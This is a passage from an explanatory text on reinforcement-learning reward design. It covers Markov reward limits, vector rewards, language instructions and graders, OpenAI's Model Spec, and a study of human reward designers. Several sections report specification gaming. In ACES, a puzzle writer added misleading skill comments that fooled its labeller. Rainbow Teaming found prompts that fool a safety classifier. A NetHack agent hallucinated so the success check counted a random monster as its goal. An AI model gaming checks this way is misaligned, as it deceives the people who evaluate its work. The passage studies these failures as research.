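Abel and colleagues also wrote algorithms that take a known environment and a task, and either return a suitable reward function or report that none exists. They tested one on small environments, typically with four states and three actions, using 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward function, and this became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. But random sets of policies don't resemble the tasks people usually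 want done, so the experiment gives little idea of how often real goals have no suitable reward function.

### Several objectives, risk and what could have happened

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove impossibility results for three broad classes of task. They require a reward function to rank all policies correctly, not just identify the best one. A designer who already knows the desired behaviour in detail can easily make it the best policy by giving a reward of 1 for the prescribed action in each state and 0 for any other. Skalse and Abate want the full ranking because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the order of the imperfect ones matters. This standard is demanding, because a goal can fail it only because the reward misorders two terrible policies, even if nobody cares which is worse.

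For tasks with several objectives, they prove that if any Markov reward ranks policies correctly, then a fixed weighted sum of the separate rewards does too. So, except in trivial cases, a Markov reward cannot express strict priorities between objectives, or the goals of maximising whichever objective is doing worst, meeting as many targets as possible, or maximising one objective while keeping another above a threshold.

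Thresholds are common in practice. Suppose a delivery company wants to deliver as many parcels as possible, with at most 10 late parcels a day on average, and has three routes:

| Route | Parcels delivered | Late parcels |
|---|---|---|
| Town | 120 | 12 |
| Suburb | 98 | 8 |
| Village | 80 | 4 |

The suburb route is the best single route within the limit. Suppose the reward is 1 for each parcel delivered, minus a penalty w for each late one. The suburb route then beats the town route only if w is above 5.5, and it beats the village route only if w is below 4.5, so no value of w makes it the best.

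The company could do better by taking the town route on three days out of four and the village route on the fourth, which delivers an average of 110 parcels a day with exactly 10 late. But no fixed penalty makes this mix score higher than every alternative either. At w = 5 the town and village routes both score 60, so every mix of the two also scores 60. At any other penalty, one of the two routes scores higher than any mix of them.

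The company's goal also breaks independence. The suburb route ranks above the town route, which exceeds the limit. But if a coin toss will send the van to the village half the time anyway, the town route is the better choice for the other half. Town and village together average 100 parcels with 8 late, while suburb and village average 89 with 6 late. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and show that such limits can also break continuity.

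A risk-averse designer might prefer 5 units of reward for certain to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has the higher average. Economists usually model this preference with a utility that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root of the total reward. For a robot that earns 1 unit per can, the first can adds 1 to this utility, the second adds 0.41 and the third adds 0.32. A Markov reward can't follow this pattern because it depends only on the latest step, which doesn't include the number of cans already collected. Skalse and Abate prove that, when the discount factor is at least 0.5, if two Markov rewards rank all possible histories in the same order, the returns from one are a rescaled and shifted version of the returns from the other. A second Markov reward therefore can't reproduce any of the standard risk-averse utilities of the original return.

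Their result assumes a fixed discount factor, but Bowling and colleagues let the discount vary from step to step. Suppose the utility of n cans is 1 − (½)ⁿ, which gives 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 for one, two and three cans. A reward of 0.5 per can produces exactly these numbers if each can also halves the weight of all later rewards. A robot with this utility is very risk-averse, since it prefers one certain can to an even chance of any number of cans. Silver and colleagues wrote that a scalar reward can represent risk-averse utilities, and this is true of some such utilities if the discount can vary.

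Skalse and Abate call their third class modal tasks, which depend on what the agent could do as well as what it does. For example, a robot might be required to always be able to return to its starting point, whether or not it ever goes back. In any one building, a designer could find every door that locks behind the robot and penalise going through it. In another building, the same door might open from both sides, and the penalty would be wrong. Skalse and Abate prove that an ordinary reward function can express a modal task in each particular environment, but that no single reward function can express it in all of them, unless the modal part makes no real difference.

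The designer could instead have a program check whether a way back exists and add the result to the robot's observations. But the program would need a good model of the building, and people often use reinforcement learning because they don't have one. Modal instructions would be useful for robots that train in simulation, since staying well away from danger leaves some margin for errors in the simulator.

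A related kind of goal concerns what an agent would do in a situation that never comes up. For example, an employer may want staff to know the fire drill even if there is never a fire. Two policies that differ only in an unreachable state produce the same histories and so the same return. Bowling and colleagues exclude such goals by assuming that preferences between policies depend only on the histories the policies produce.

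### The case for vector rewards

In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues argue against Silver and colleagues that an agent should receive a vector, a list of rewards with one entry for each objective. They note that a weighted sum can never favour some compromises, such as the suburb route. Silver and colleagues had described maximising a scalar as the general problem and multiple objectives as a special case. Vamplew and colleagues reply that the scalar is the special case, since it is a list with one entry. This is correct, but somebody still has to supply a rule for choosing between the objectives, as with the can-collecting robot's two scores.

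Their argument about changing priorities seems stronger. If the delivery company lowers its limit from 10 late parcels to 5, a system that has learned about deliveries and lateness separately can switch routes at once. A system trained only on the total can't separate out the effect of lateness, and may have to learn again. Separate entries also make a bad decision easier to explain, because people can check which objective the system gave up and how much it got in return. Vamplew and colleagues propose a cycle in which the system learns policies for many possible trade-offs, people choose one, and then they revise their choice after seeing the results.

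They also argue from biology that no single objective explains animal behaviour, because animals have separate drives for food, water, company and avoiding pain, and the brain values food more as hunger rises. But a scalar reward can depend on the state, which includes the animal's hunger. A rule that gives 5 for food when the animal is hungry and 1 when it is full is an ordinary Markov reward. Having many needs is compatible with a single number that combines them.

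Vamplew and colleagues also argue that scalar rewards are dangerous. Silver and colleagues had imagined an agent that earns +1 for each round pebble it collects, and suggested that it might learn to use tools, persuade people to help and even build a corporation. Vamplew and colleagues compare this to a thought experiment in which a superintelligent system consumes all available resources to make paperclips. Both rewards are dangerous because they leave out nearly everything people care about. A vector reward that only added an entry for seashells would have the same problem. Vectors make it easier to add an entry for safety and set a minimum for it, but someone still has to think of doing so.

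### Ways to rescue the hypothesis

One reply to these examples is to add memory to the state. If Bob alternates between the two states and the state records his previous action, Alice can give a reward of 1 whenever the new action differs from the last one. The mixed policies then earn 1 at every step after the first, and the matching policies earn nothing. Memory can also help represent risk aversion. If the state includes the number of cans collected so far, the designer can give 1 for the first can, 0.41 for the second and so on.

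Adding memory to the state increases the number of states. Recording one earlier action with two possible values doubles the number, and recording ten such actions multiplies it by 1,024. The system then has less experience of each state to learn from. The designer also has to know in advance what to record. Memory also doesn't help when values can't be compared, or when a safety rule must have absolute priority.

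If the reward can depend on the whole history, nobody has to choose what to record. When the preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, rewarding each step with the utility it adds always works. But computing the reward then requires a complete memory of what has happened, and the number of possible histories grows very quickly. With ten possible steps at each point, there are 10²⁰ histories of length twenty. Abel and colleagues give this growth as one reason for studying only Markov rewards. They add that these rewards are standard in the field and give an intuitive measure of how good a situation is right now.

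This is less of a problem when a task is short and a grader sees all of it. When language models are trained on single answers, the whole answer usually counts as one action, so a grader can reward a proof for putting its steps in the right order. The problem returns when the goal covers many separate answers, for example if a tutor should avoid giving the same student the same explanation twice.

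The last reply is that the excluded goals are incoherent, so the hypothesis does not need to cover them. This is convincing for some goals, such as those based on circular preferences. Someone who prefers the train to the bus, the bus to the car and the car to the train would pay a little for each swap and end up with their original option and less money.

It is also fairly convincing for one common model of risk aversion, which subtracts a multiple of the variance (a measure of spread) from the average return. If the multiple is 3, an even chance of 0 or 1, which has an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25. A certain 0 scores 0. The robot would therefore choose nothing over a free coin toss for a can, which is hard to defend as a goal.

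But it is not obviously incoherent to want a varied diet, or for a delivery company to limit late parcels. A defender of the reward hypothesis could redescribe the outcomes, for example by counting "fish for the second night running" as a different meal from "fish", though the reward then depends on a memory of earlier meals. Redescription can also make the choices in Allais's puzzle fit a scalar reward, if winning nothing is worse for someone who has just turned down a certain million. With enough redescription, however, almost any behaviour fits some reward function, and the hypothesis no longer rules much out.

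The disagreement is largely about what counts as a goal, since the theorems don't contradict each other. Skalse and Abate titled an earlier version of their work *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, while Bowling and colleagues decline to call the hypothesis true or false and list the conditions under which it holds. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* takes a position between them. It treats the hypothesis as one of three assumptions that the field rarely examines. The other two are the focus on environments over agents and the view of learning as the search for a final solution. It recommends that researchers keep using rewards, but check what the five conditions exclude and stay open to other ways of describing goals.

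Designers can also use reinforcement learning without a fixed reward function. Skalse and Abate point to existing algorithms for strict priorities, limits, risk and some modal tasks. For the delivery company, an algorithm could raise the penalty for late parcels whenever the running average goes above 10 and lower it whenever the average falls below. Each update would still use a single number, but the rule for producing it would keep changing. The penalty would stay near 5, and the van would switch between the town and village routes, taking the town route about three days out of four.

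## Why not state the task in words?

A designer who wants to train a household robot to "clean the room" by trial and error must decide which results count as clean, and there are several reasonable answers. Most people would rather give the robot this task in words than in numbers, because the instruction is shorter than a reward function and a person who hears it usually does something sensible.

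### Three rewards for one instruction

Suppose a room contains 12 loose objects and a lot of dust, and the robot has ten minutes. The designer could penalise each loose object that the camera can still see at the end, reward each object that ends up in its proper place, or reward each gram of dust the robot collects. Three plans might turn out like this:

| Plan | Objects still visible | Objects in their places | Dust collected |
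|---|---|---|---|
| Push everything under the bed | 0 | 0 | 0 g |
| Put objects away one at a time | 4 | 8 | 0 g |
| Vacuum around the objects | 12 | 0 | 45 g |

The penalty for visible objects favours pushing everything under the bed. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a robot that minimises visible clutter might hide things under tables and in the wrong cabinets. The reward for having objects in their places favours putting them away, and the reward for removing dust favours vacuuming around the mess.

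Each plan would suit somebody. A person with guests at the door might be happy with the bed, someone who needs to find their keys tomorrow would want things put away, and someone with asthma might care only about the dust. So the right reward depends on facts about the speaker that aren't in the sentence.

The rewards also allow unintended behaviour. Given half an hour, the robot could put all 12 objects away, but under the penalty for visible objects it would score no higher than if it had pushed them under the bed. A robot rewarded for the dust it collects could empty its bag onto the floor and pick up the same 45 grams again.

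### What an instruction leaves open

One difficulty is that words are ambiguous. "Clean" can mean tidy, free of dust or disinfected, and even a plainer word like "above" can be unclear. In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) trained an agent to move coloured blocks around a grid, and had to decide whether a block in the top right corner is "above" one in the bottom left. They chose, arbitrarily by their own account, to count a block as "above" another only if it is in the square directly over it.

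An instruction can also be unclear about which object it refers to. Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019), in *From Language to Goals*, trained agents to follow commands in simulated houses. In one house, the agent had to take a cup to "the bed", but there were two beds and it could not ask which one.

Instructions can also be unclear in scope, meaning how much a word or phrase covers. In "put away the books and toys on the floor", the words "on the floor" might apply only to the toys, in which case the robot should also put away the books on the desk. Similarly, "the room" may or may not include the inside of the wardrobe.

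Finally, the speaker leaves out some conditions because a person would assume them. Nobody adds "without throwing away my passport, waking the baby or using up the bleach". These gaps are harder to deal with than the others. A robot that doesn't know which bed to use can ask, but to ask about the passport it would first have to realise that the passport might matter, and the list of things that might matter has no obvious end.

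Other gaps are harmless. When someone asks for an L shape made of red blocks, they usually don't mind where it goes or which way it faces. In one of Bahdanau and colleagues' tasks, 36 such instructions had about 390 million correct results in total. A listener therefore has to work out which unstated details the speaker doesn't care about and which the speaker thought too obvious to mention.

### Something has to judge the result

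A designer can feed the instruction into the policy along with the camera image. But at the start of training the text has no connection to any action. After the robot tries something, the learning algorithm needs feedback on how well it went. As the policy-gradient update showed, that feedback has to be a number.

Designers can state a task in words without using a score. A system can copy people carrying out instructions, and a language model trained on a great deal of human text can often follow a new instruction straight away. But neither of these is learning by trial and error, which requires something to judge the system's attempts.

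An ordinary program can check whether an agent has carried out an instruction when there are only a handful of possible instructions. To cover everything a person might ask, the program would have to check any sentence against any situation. Bahdanau and colleagues point out that this would mean solving fundamental problems in language understanding just to calculate the reward. They trained a network to do the checking instead.

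### Learning the judge from examples

Bahdanau and colleagues used a reward model that takes an instruction and a picture of the grid and estimates the probability that the picture shows the finished task. The policy gets a reward of 1 if this probability is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. They trained the reward model with pictures of finished tasks as examples of success and the policy's own attempts as examples of failure.

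This works less well as the policy improves, because more of the supposed failures are really successes. The fix was to discard the 75 percent of attempts that the reward model rated highest and treat only the rest as failures.

The resulting agent succeeded 99.5 percent of the time on 990 instructions about positions, such as putting a red circle above a blue square. An agent trained on a hand-programmed reward reached 99.9 percent, but only with an extra training task. However, the learned judge needed many examples. When it had 8,000, the agent succeeded 60 percent of the time, and the best results took more than 100,000.

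For the shapes, Bahdanau and colleagues wrote no reward function and judged 200 final grids by eye. The agent built the right shape in 58 percent of them. It succeeded 92 percent of the time with four blocks on the grid but only 24 percent with eight, mostly because blocks of the other colour got in its way. So the agent seems to have understood the instructions fairly well and to have failed mainly at carrying them out.

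Learning a reward has an advantage over learning actions directly because the goal often stays the same when the way to reach it changes. Bahdanau and colleagues tested this by making red squares immovable. Success on instructions about red squares fell from 98 to 52 percent, then recovered to 69 percent after they trained the policy further with the same reward model.

Fu and colleagues tested the same idea in simulated houses. To obey "go to the fruit bowl", an agent needs a different route in each house, but a reward for seeing a fruit bowl up close works in all of them. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would make the demonstrated behaviour the best choice. They trained their network on commands, each paired with ten demonstrations. For comparison, they trained one network to copy the best actions and another on the true rewards, which a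 designer wouldn't normally have.

| What the network learned | Success on new tasks in familiar houses | Success in new houses |
|---|---|---|
| To copy actions | 19.6% | 8.5% |
| A reward, from demonstrations | 51.9% | 36.4% |
| A reward, from the true values | 74.1% | 65.7% |

These figures for the learned rewards come from a planner that knew the layout of each house and calculated the best route. When agents had to find their way by trial and error, those using the reward learned from demonstrations succeeded in only 8 percent of tasks in new houses. Adding a shaping reward based on the layout raised this to 15 percent. With the same shaping reward, agents using the reward learned from true values succeeded in 57.5 percent. Fu and colleagues suggest that small random bumps in the reward learned from demonstrations misled agents that hadn't yet found the large reward at the goal.

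When the command was to move an object, the network that produced that reward often gave it to the agent for reaching the right place without putting the object down. The command was clear to a person, but the network had learned only part of its meaning.

### Instructions and descriptions

Bahdanau and Fu both worked with commands. People also say what they like and dislike, which can be more useful. The command "Vacuum the bedroom" covers what a robot should do now, but "Dust makes me cough" also helps it decide what to do in the hallway tomorrow.

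*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) compares instructions with descriptions in a game about picking mushrooms. An instruction names a mushroom to take, while a description gives the value of one feature, such as a colour. Green adds 2 points and blue subtracts 2, spots add 1 and stripes subtract 1, and being red or solid adds nothing. A spotted green mushroom is therefore worth 3 points.

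Each patch contains three of the nine possible mushrooms. Suppose the patch in view has a spotted red one, a solid blue one and a striped blue one, and the guide can send the tourist only one message. The tourist takes the message literally and chooses at random when it doesn't help. The expected scores are:

| Message | This patch | Average at each later patch |
|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1 | 0.25 |
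| "Blue is worth −2" | 1 | 0.96 |
| "Green is worth +2" | −1.33 | 1.29 |

If the tourist visits only this patch, the instruction is as good as the description of blue. With more mushrooms to choose from, a single description would be less likely to pick out the best one. If the tourist will visit one more patch, the description of blue is better than the instruction. With eight or more to come, the description of green is best, although it doesn't help the tourist choose among the mushrooms in view. Sumers and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. Instructions work well for a closely supervised agent, but descriptions are better when it has to act alone for longer.

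A listener can also learn from the speaker's choice of message. If Alice announces that she ate some of the cookies, Bob will assume that she didn't eat them all, because otherwise she would have said so. Sumers and colleagues built a listener that applies this kind of reasoning to rewards:

P(w | u) ∝ P(w) × Σ P(H) × P(u | w, H)

Here u is the message, w is a possible set of values for the features, H is the number of patches the speaker has in mind, and the sum is over possible values of H. ∝ means "is proportional to". For each set of values, the listener works out how likely a helpful speaker would be to choose this message for the patch in view. The values that make this choice most likely become more probable.

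A literal listener told to take the spotted red mushroom will pick at random if the next patch doesn't have one. A listener that reasons about the speaker can infer that spots are probably good or blue is probably bad, and use that when choosing at the next patch. It can also infer that someone who gives an instruction probably has only the current patch in mind, so it shouldn't conclude too much from the instruction about other patches.

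To see how real people choose between instructions and descriptions, Sumers and colleagues recruited 119 participants online and kept the 99 who passed their checks. Each participant advised 28 tourists, which gave 2,772 messages. Each tourist would visit one patch that the participant could see and zero, one or three that the participant couldn't. Participants picked an instruction or a description from menus and never found out how the tourists did. Nearly all participants used both. Instructions were more common for tourists visiting only the visible patch, and descriptions were more common for the others.

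Sumers and colleagues then gave the messages to several simulated listeners and calculated how well each would do at a later patch. Random choices would average 0 and perfect choices 1.75.

| Listener | Average reward at a later patch |
|---|---|
| Takes the message literally | 0.79 |
| Assumes the speaker has one patch in mind | 0.83 |
| Assumes the speaker has four patches in mind | 0.91 |
| Knows the actual number of patches | 0.93 |
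| Infers the number from the message | 0.94 |

Reasoning about the speaker therefore helped, mostly when the message was an instruction. The advice also helped a listener that then learned from its own rewards. Over 25 choices, a learner fell 12.1 points short of perfect play with no advice, 10.2 when it took the advice literally, and 9.6 when it inferred the number of patches.

However, a listener can do worse by reading too much into a message. In simulations by Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), reported in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, the speaker thought only about the current patch, but the listener assumed the speaker was thinking further ahead. This listener did worse than one that took every message literally.

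The task in the experiment was also much easier than interpreting "clean the room". Speaker and listener agreed on what "green" meant, only six features mattered, and participants chose from a short menu. The listener never had to wonder whether the speaker had left out something like the passport. Even so, participants didn't quite behave as the model predicted, often giving a feature's true value when an exaggerated one would have steered the tourist better.

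### Language models as graders

Bahdanau and colleagues needed 100,000 examples to teach a network what 36 instructions meant. A large language model has already learned roughly what most words mean, so a designer can write down the criteria and have the model apply them.

One way to state a task in words is to write a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. A rubric for tidying a room might give 4 points for a clear floor, 4 for objects in their places and 2 for a dust-free surface, and take away 10 if anything gets broken. A grader looks at the result, decides which criteria it meets and adds up the points. A rubric can easily include conditions that would be very hard to program, such as "nothing valuable is in the bin". But the designer still has to choose the points, and the grader still has to decide whether a jacket on the back of a chair is in its place.

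Another way is to give the grader a written principle and two results, and ask which result fits it better. A reward model then learns from many such choices to score results, much as it can from comparisons made by people.

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) used this second method for NetHack, a computer game in which the player explores a dungeon. The game sometimes displays short messages such as "The door opens." *Motif* showed pairs of these messages to Llama 2, a language model from Meta, asked which was the better sign of progress, and trained a reward model on the answers. It also reduced the reward for a message each time that message reappeared in the same game, which makes the reward depend on history and avoids some of the limits of Markov rewards.

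An agent trained only on this reward got a higher game score than one trained on the game score itself. Small additions to the prompt also changed how agents played. When Klissarov and colleagues asked Llama 2 to prefer players who maximise their gold, the agent collected about twice as much. Asking it to prefer players who engage in combat led to 150 percent more kills. In this game at least, a designer could steer an agent with a sentence, as long as a language model turned the sentence into a reward.

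### How far to trust a grader's agreement with people

A language-model grader can be tested by how often it agrees with people, but a high percentage can be misleading. Suppose people and the grader each accept 90 percent of answers. Even if the grader chose which answers to accept at random, it would agree with people 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Agreement of 88 percent is then only a third of the way from the 82 percent expected by chance to 100 percent.

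Agreement also depends on which answers the grader sees, and training changes those. Suppose a grader judges 98 percent of a model's answers correctly and wrongly accepts the other 2 percent, which all contain the same reassuring phrase. If training teaches the model to put that phrase in half its answers, and those answers are still bad, the grader will be wrong half the time.

Dharna and colleagues describe two cases in which a search process found such weaknesses. The first involved ACES, a system that filled an archive with varied programming puzzles. One language model wrote the puzzles, and another labelled the skills each puzzle required. In a run that started from only three puzzles, the writer began adding comments listing impressive skills the code didn't use. The labeller copied these lists, so the archive looked much more varied than it was. The researchers fixed this by showing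 the labeller the code without the comments.

The other case was Rainbow Teaming, which searched for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers. A classifier scored how unsafe each answer was. The search found strange prompts that led the classifier to mark safe answers as unsafe, so the archive of prompts filled with attacks that didn't work. Replacing the score with a judge that compared answers reduced the problem.

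Neither project trained a model to follow instructions, so their results don't show how often this happens in that kind of training. But they do suggest testing a grader on outputs from late in training as well as on ordinary answers. It also helps to give the grader only the information it needs.

### The agent that hallucinated its goal

Klissarov and colleagues also tried a harder NetHack task, in which the agent has to find a character called the oracle deep in the dungeon. Their agent succeeded about 30 percent of the time, while no earlier method had made real progress without human demonstrations. But when they watched it play, it almost never left the first level.

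The agent had learned to wait, sometimes for thousands of turns, until it met a monster called a yellow mold. It killed the mold and ate the corpse, which made its character hallucinate. In NetHack, a hallucinating player sees monsters as other creatures, chosen at random. The agent then stayed near another monster without attacking it until the monster looked like the oracle. The program that checked for success counted this monster as the oracle and marked the task as complete.

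The agent was trained on a weighted sum of the reward learned from Llama 2's preferences and the environment's own reward of 50 for finding the oracle. The reward for the hallucination came from the environment, but an agent trained on the environment's reward alone never discovered the trick, probably because it lacked the skills to survive long enough. The agent seems to have learned those skills from the Llama 2 reward. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", because each reward led to acceptable behaviour when used alone.

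The instruction "find the oracle" would be hard to misunderstand, so clearer wording wouldn't have helped. The fault was in the check, which was based on how a nearby character appeared. When Klissarov and colleagues changed the task so that success during hallucinations didn't count, their method still worked, though less often.

When Klissarov and colleagues reworded Llama 2's prompt while keeping its meaning almost the same, the agent instead learned to go down into the dungeon and look for the real oracle. Nobody could have predicted this change by reading the prompt. Two prompts that mean the same to a person can therefore lead to very different behaviour after training, which is worrying for anyone who hopes to control a system through careful wording.

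### OpenAI's Model Spec

Developers of language models constantly face the "clean the room" problem, because users rarely spell out everything they want. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision of the Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI says it made the revision because models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

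The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The first is the foundation. Under the Spec, a model should normally follow instructions because they are usually the clearest evidence of what someone values, but it should also consider other evidence. A new subsection covers how a model should use earlier conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). OpenAI also removed much of its detailed guidance on style.

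A robot using this approach might infer from an earlier conversation which room the user means, and from a remark about asthma that "clean" is mainly about dust. Harm minimisation would give it a reason not to throw away the passport, even though nobody mentioned it.

The Spec also has a chain of command for conflicting instructions. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their own applications within those limits, and users direct the model within the limits set by both. If the company that sells the robot forbids it to open locked cupboards, a user's instruction to "clean everything" doesn't override that.

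A longer document still leaves room for interpretation. In an earlier explanation of the Spec, OpenAI wrote that its preamble should help resolve ambiguity in how to apply the rest. Examples can help too, just as Bahdanau and colleagues' network learned what "above" meant from pictures of finished grids. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. This is a serious objection if the examples are meant to settle ambiguity, since a robot would learn very little about the jacket on the chair from a photograph of a spotless room and one of a filthy room.

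Writing the Spec also doesn't make a model follow it. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (凤凰网, 2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version and is exploring new training methods to help them do so. If those methods use reinforcement learning, a grader will have to give each answer a numerical score for how well it fits the Spec.

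## How well do people write and read reward functions?

Most people who design reward functions do it by trial and error. They write a reward, train an agent on it, watch what the agent does, then change the reward and train again. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners, and 22 of them had designed their latest reward function this way. Seven had changed a reward because their agent was exploiting a loophole in it.

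Trial and error may be a reasonable way to design rewards, since programmers also run their code and fix whatever breaks. But it works only if somebody notices the faults, and some appear only in conditions that nobody tried. Booth and colleagues therefore watched people design rewards for a task so small that a computer could calculate the best policy for any reward they wrote.

### The hungry and thirsty agent

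The task takes place on a grid with food in one corner, water in another, and walls that block some moves. On each of 200 steps, the agent can move one square, eat or drink. Its job is to be fed on as many steps as possible. A meal keeps it fed for only one step, and it can't eat while thirsty. After a drink, it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty again on each step. The best plan is to eat until thirsty, walk to the water, drink once and walk back.

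Participants had to choose four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. This table shows the reward that states the task exactly, next to the one that participant 25 wrote:

| State | Exact reward | Participant 25's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1.0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Fed but thirsty | 1 | −0.35 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |

A correct reward existed, and every available learning algorithm could learn from it, so the limits on what rewards can express don't matter here. Still, 97 percent of participants added rewards or penalties for something other than being fed.

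The 30 participants came from four American research universities. All of them had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research or passed a course that covered it in depth. Seventeen were doctoral students and seven were undergraduates. Each had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents. They tried about four rewards on average. Half of them identified a specific fault in a reward before changing it at least once. One realised that a heavy penalty for being hungry and thirsty would punish the agent for walking back to the water.

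Booth and colleagues then calculated the best policy for each submitted reward. They counted a reward as valid if this policy kept the agent fed as often as the best policy for the exact reward did. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards (83 percent) were valid. With food and water in opposite corners, only 14 (47 percent) were. Poor learning can't explain these failures, because the test used calculated policies instead of learned ones.

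The first 12 participants worked on a 6×6 grid. They struggled, so the other 18 got a 4×4 grid. In the hardest layout, 4 of the first 12 participants wrote valid rewards, compared with 10 of the other 18.

### Why endless drinking wins

Participant 25 reasoned that being fed and not thirsty is best, that being hungry and thirsty is worst, and that avoiding thirst matters more than avoiding hunger. These judgements are sensible, since a thirsty agent can't eat, but the best policy under the resulting reward is to stand at the water and drink forever.

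On the smaller grid, food and water can be nine steps apart. Suppose the agent has just had a drink and manages to reach the food before it gets thirsty. It will then eat ten meals on average, and the round trip looks like this:

| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food, hungry but not thirsty | 9 | 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 |
| Eat without getting thirsty | 9 | 9 × 1.0 = 9 |
| Eat once more and get thirsty | 1 | −0.35 |
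| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | 9 × −1.0 = −9 |
| Drink | 1 | 0.3 |
| Total | 29 | 2.65 |

If the agent stays at the water and drinks for those 29 steps, it gets 29 × 0.3 = 8.7. The trip to the food was also lucky, because in about 61 percent of attempts the agent gets thirsty before it reaches the food and has to turn back without a meal.

The result depends on the distance between food and water. With food only three steps away, a lucky trip takes 17 steps and earns 6.85, while drinking for 17 steps earns 5.1. When unlucky trips are included, the two plans earn nearly the same. Each extra step between food and water adds −1 to the walk back, so a reward that works in one layout can fail in another.

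Participant 25's ranking of the four states would have worked with different numbers. The numbers [−0.02, 0, −0.01, 1], in the order of the first table, give the same ranking, but with them the lucky nine-step trip earns 8.81 and endless drinking earns 0. Participant 25 had judged how good it is to be in each state, but a learning algorithm adds up the rewards from every step, including the steps spent walking. The total therefore depends on the sizes of the numbers and on how long the agent spends in each state.

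Booth and colleagues asked participants to think aloud, and 83 percent described ranking states by how good they were. Only 30 percent mentioned rewards adding up. One of these, participant 23, pointed out that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water instead of sending it to look for food. Yet participant 23 submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state, and it failed when food and water were in opposite corners. Knowing about this risk may not help designers much unless they also calculate the total reward the agent would get by staying put.

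Booth and colleagues conclude that ignoring accumulation was the main cause of invalid rewards. The worked example supports this, but ranking states isn't always harmful. About 25 participants ranked states, and 14 of the 30 rewards were valid in the hardest layout, so at least nine people must have ranked states and still written valid rewards.

The study covered a single task, and most participants were students with an hour to spend on it. Experienced designers with more time might do better, but they would usually have to choose more than four numbers, with no exact reward to check them against. The results support treating a written reward as evidence of what its designer wants rather than an exact statement of it, which is the idea behind inverse reward design.

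### Rewards that suit one algorithm

Trial and error can also produce a reward that works only with the algorithm the designer used. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that does well on its training examples and badly on new ones.

They tried 5,196 different rewards on the same task using Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the return from each action in each state. They scored each reward by the number of steps on which agents were fed during training. They then changed either the discount factor or the learning rate and compared the rankings of the rewards using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was between 0.04 and 0.12, so how well a reward worked with one setting barely helped predict how well it would work with another.

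One of these rewards gave 0.1 for being fed and not thirsty and −1 for everything else. Over the whole of training, agents were fed on about 94,000 steps with a discount factor of 0.8, but on about 13,000 with a discount factor of 0.99. Some sensitivity to the discount factor is expected, because changing it can change which policy is best. But rankings of rewards also differed between learning algorithms, even for rewards that participants had written and that were valid in easy layouts.

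Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting by the participants themselves. They took the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, and used three standard algorithms to test every reward these participants had tried. In 15 of the 22 cases, an abandoned reward did clearly better than the submitted one with at least one algorithm. For instance, with the DDQN algorithm, a reward that Participant 20 abandoned kept agents fed on 138,092 steps, while the one they submitted did so on 1,031.

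This test finds overfitting rather easily. A participant counted as having overfitted if any abandoned reward beat the final one with any of the three algorithms. The required margin was 20,000 steps over 5,000 attempts, or only four steps per attempt. The study had also asked participants for a reward and an algorithm that worked well together, so they had little reason to care how well the reward worked with other algorithms.

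Overfitting matters more when researchers use a reward to compare algorithms, because the comparison may favour the algorithm the designer used to tune it. Booth and colleagues therefore recommend writing two reward functions. The first states the task and stays fixed so that researchers can measure results with it. Researchers can freely adjust the second to help a particular algorithm learn.

### Adding hints without changing the goal

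The points that participants gave for not being thirsty are an example of reward shaping, since they were meant to guide the agent towards eating. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes a well-known early failure of shaping. The agent had to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In the first experiments, it received a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away. It rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, gaining reward when it headed towards the goal and losing none when it headed away.

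Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with a short row of positions. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step towards the goal, a step forward gives 3 − 1 = 2 and a step back gives −1, so each forward-and-back pair gives 1. With no discounting and no time limit, an agent can get more reward by going back and forth than by reaching the goal.

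The fix is to subtract 3 for every step away from the goal. The agent then earns 2 − 4 = −2 for a step forward and a step back, the same as without shaping.

The potentials that fixed the reward for chess captures do the same in any task. When the agent moves from state s, with potential Φ(s), to the next state s′, it gets this extra reward:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see why this is safe, follow the agent through four states, s₀ to s₃, and discount the extra rewards as usual:

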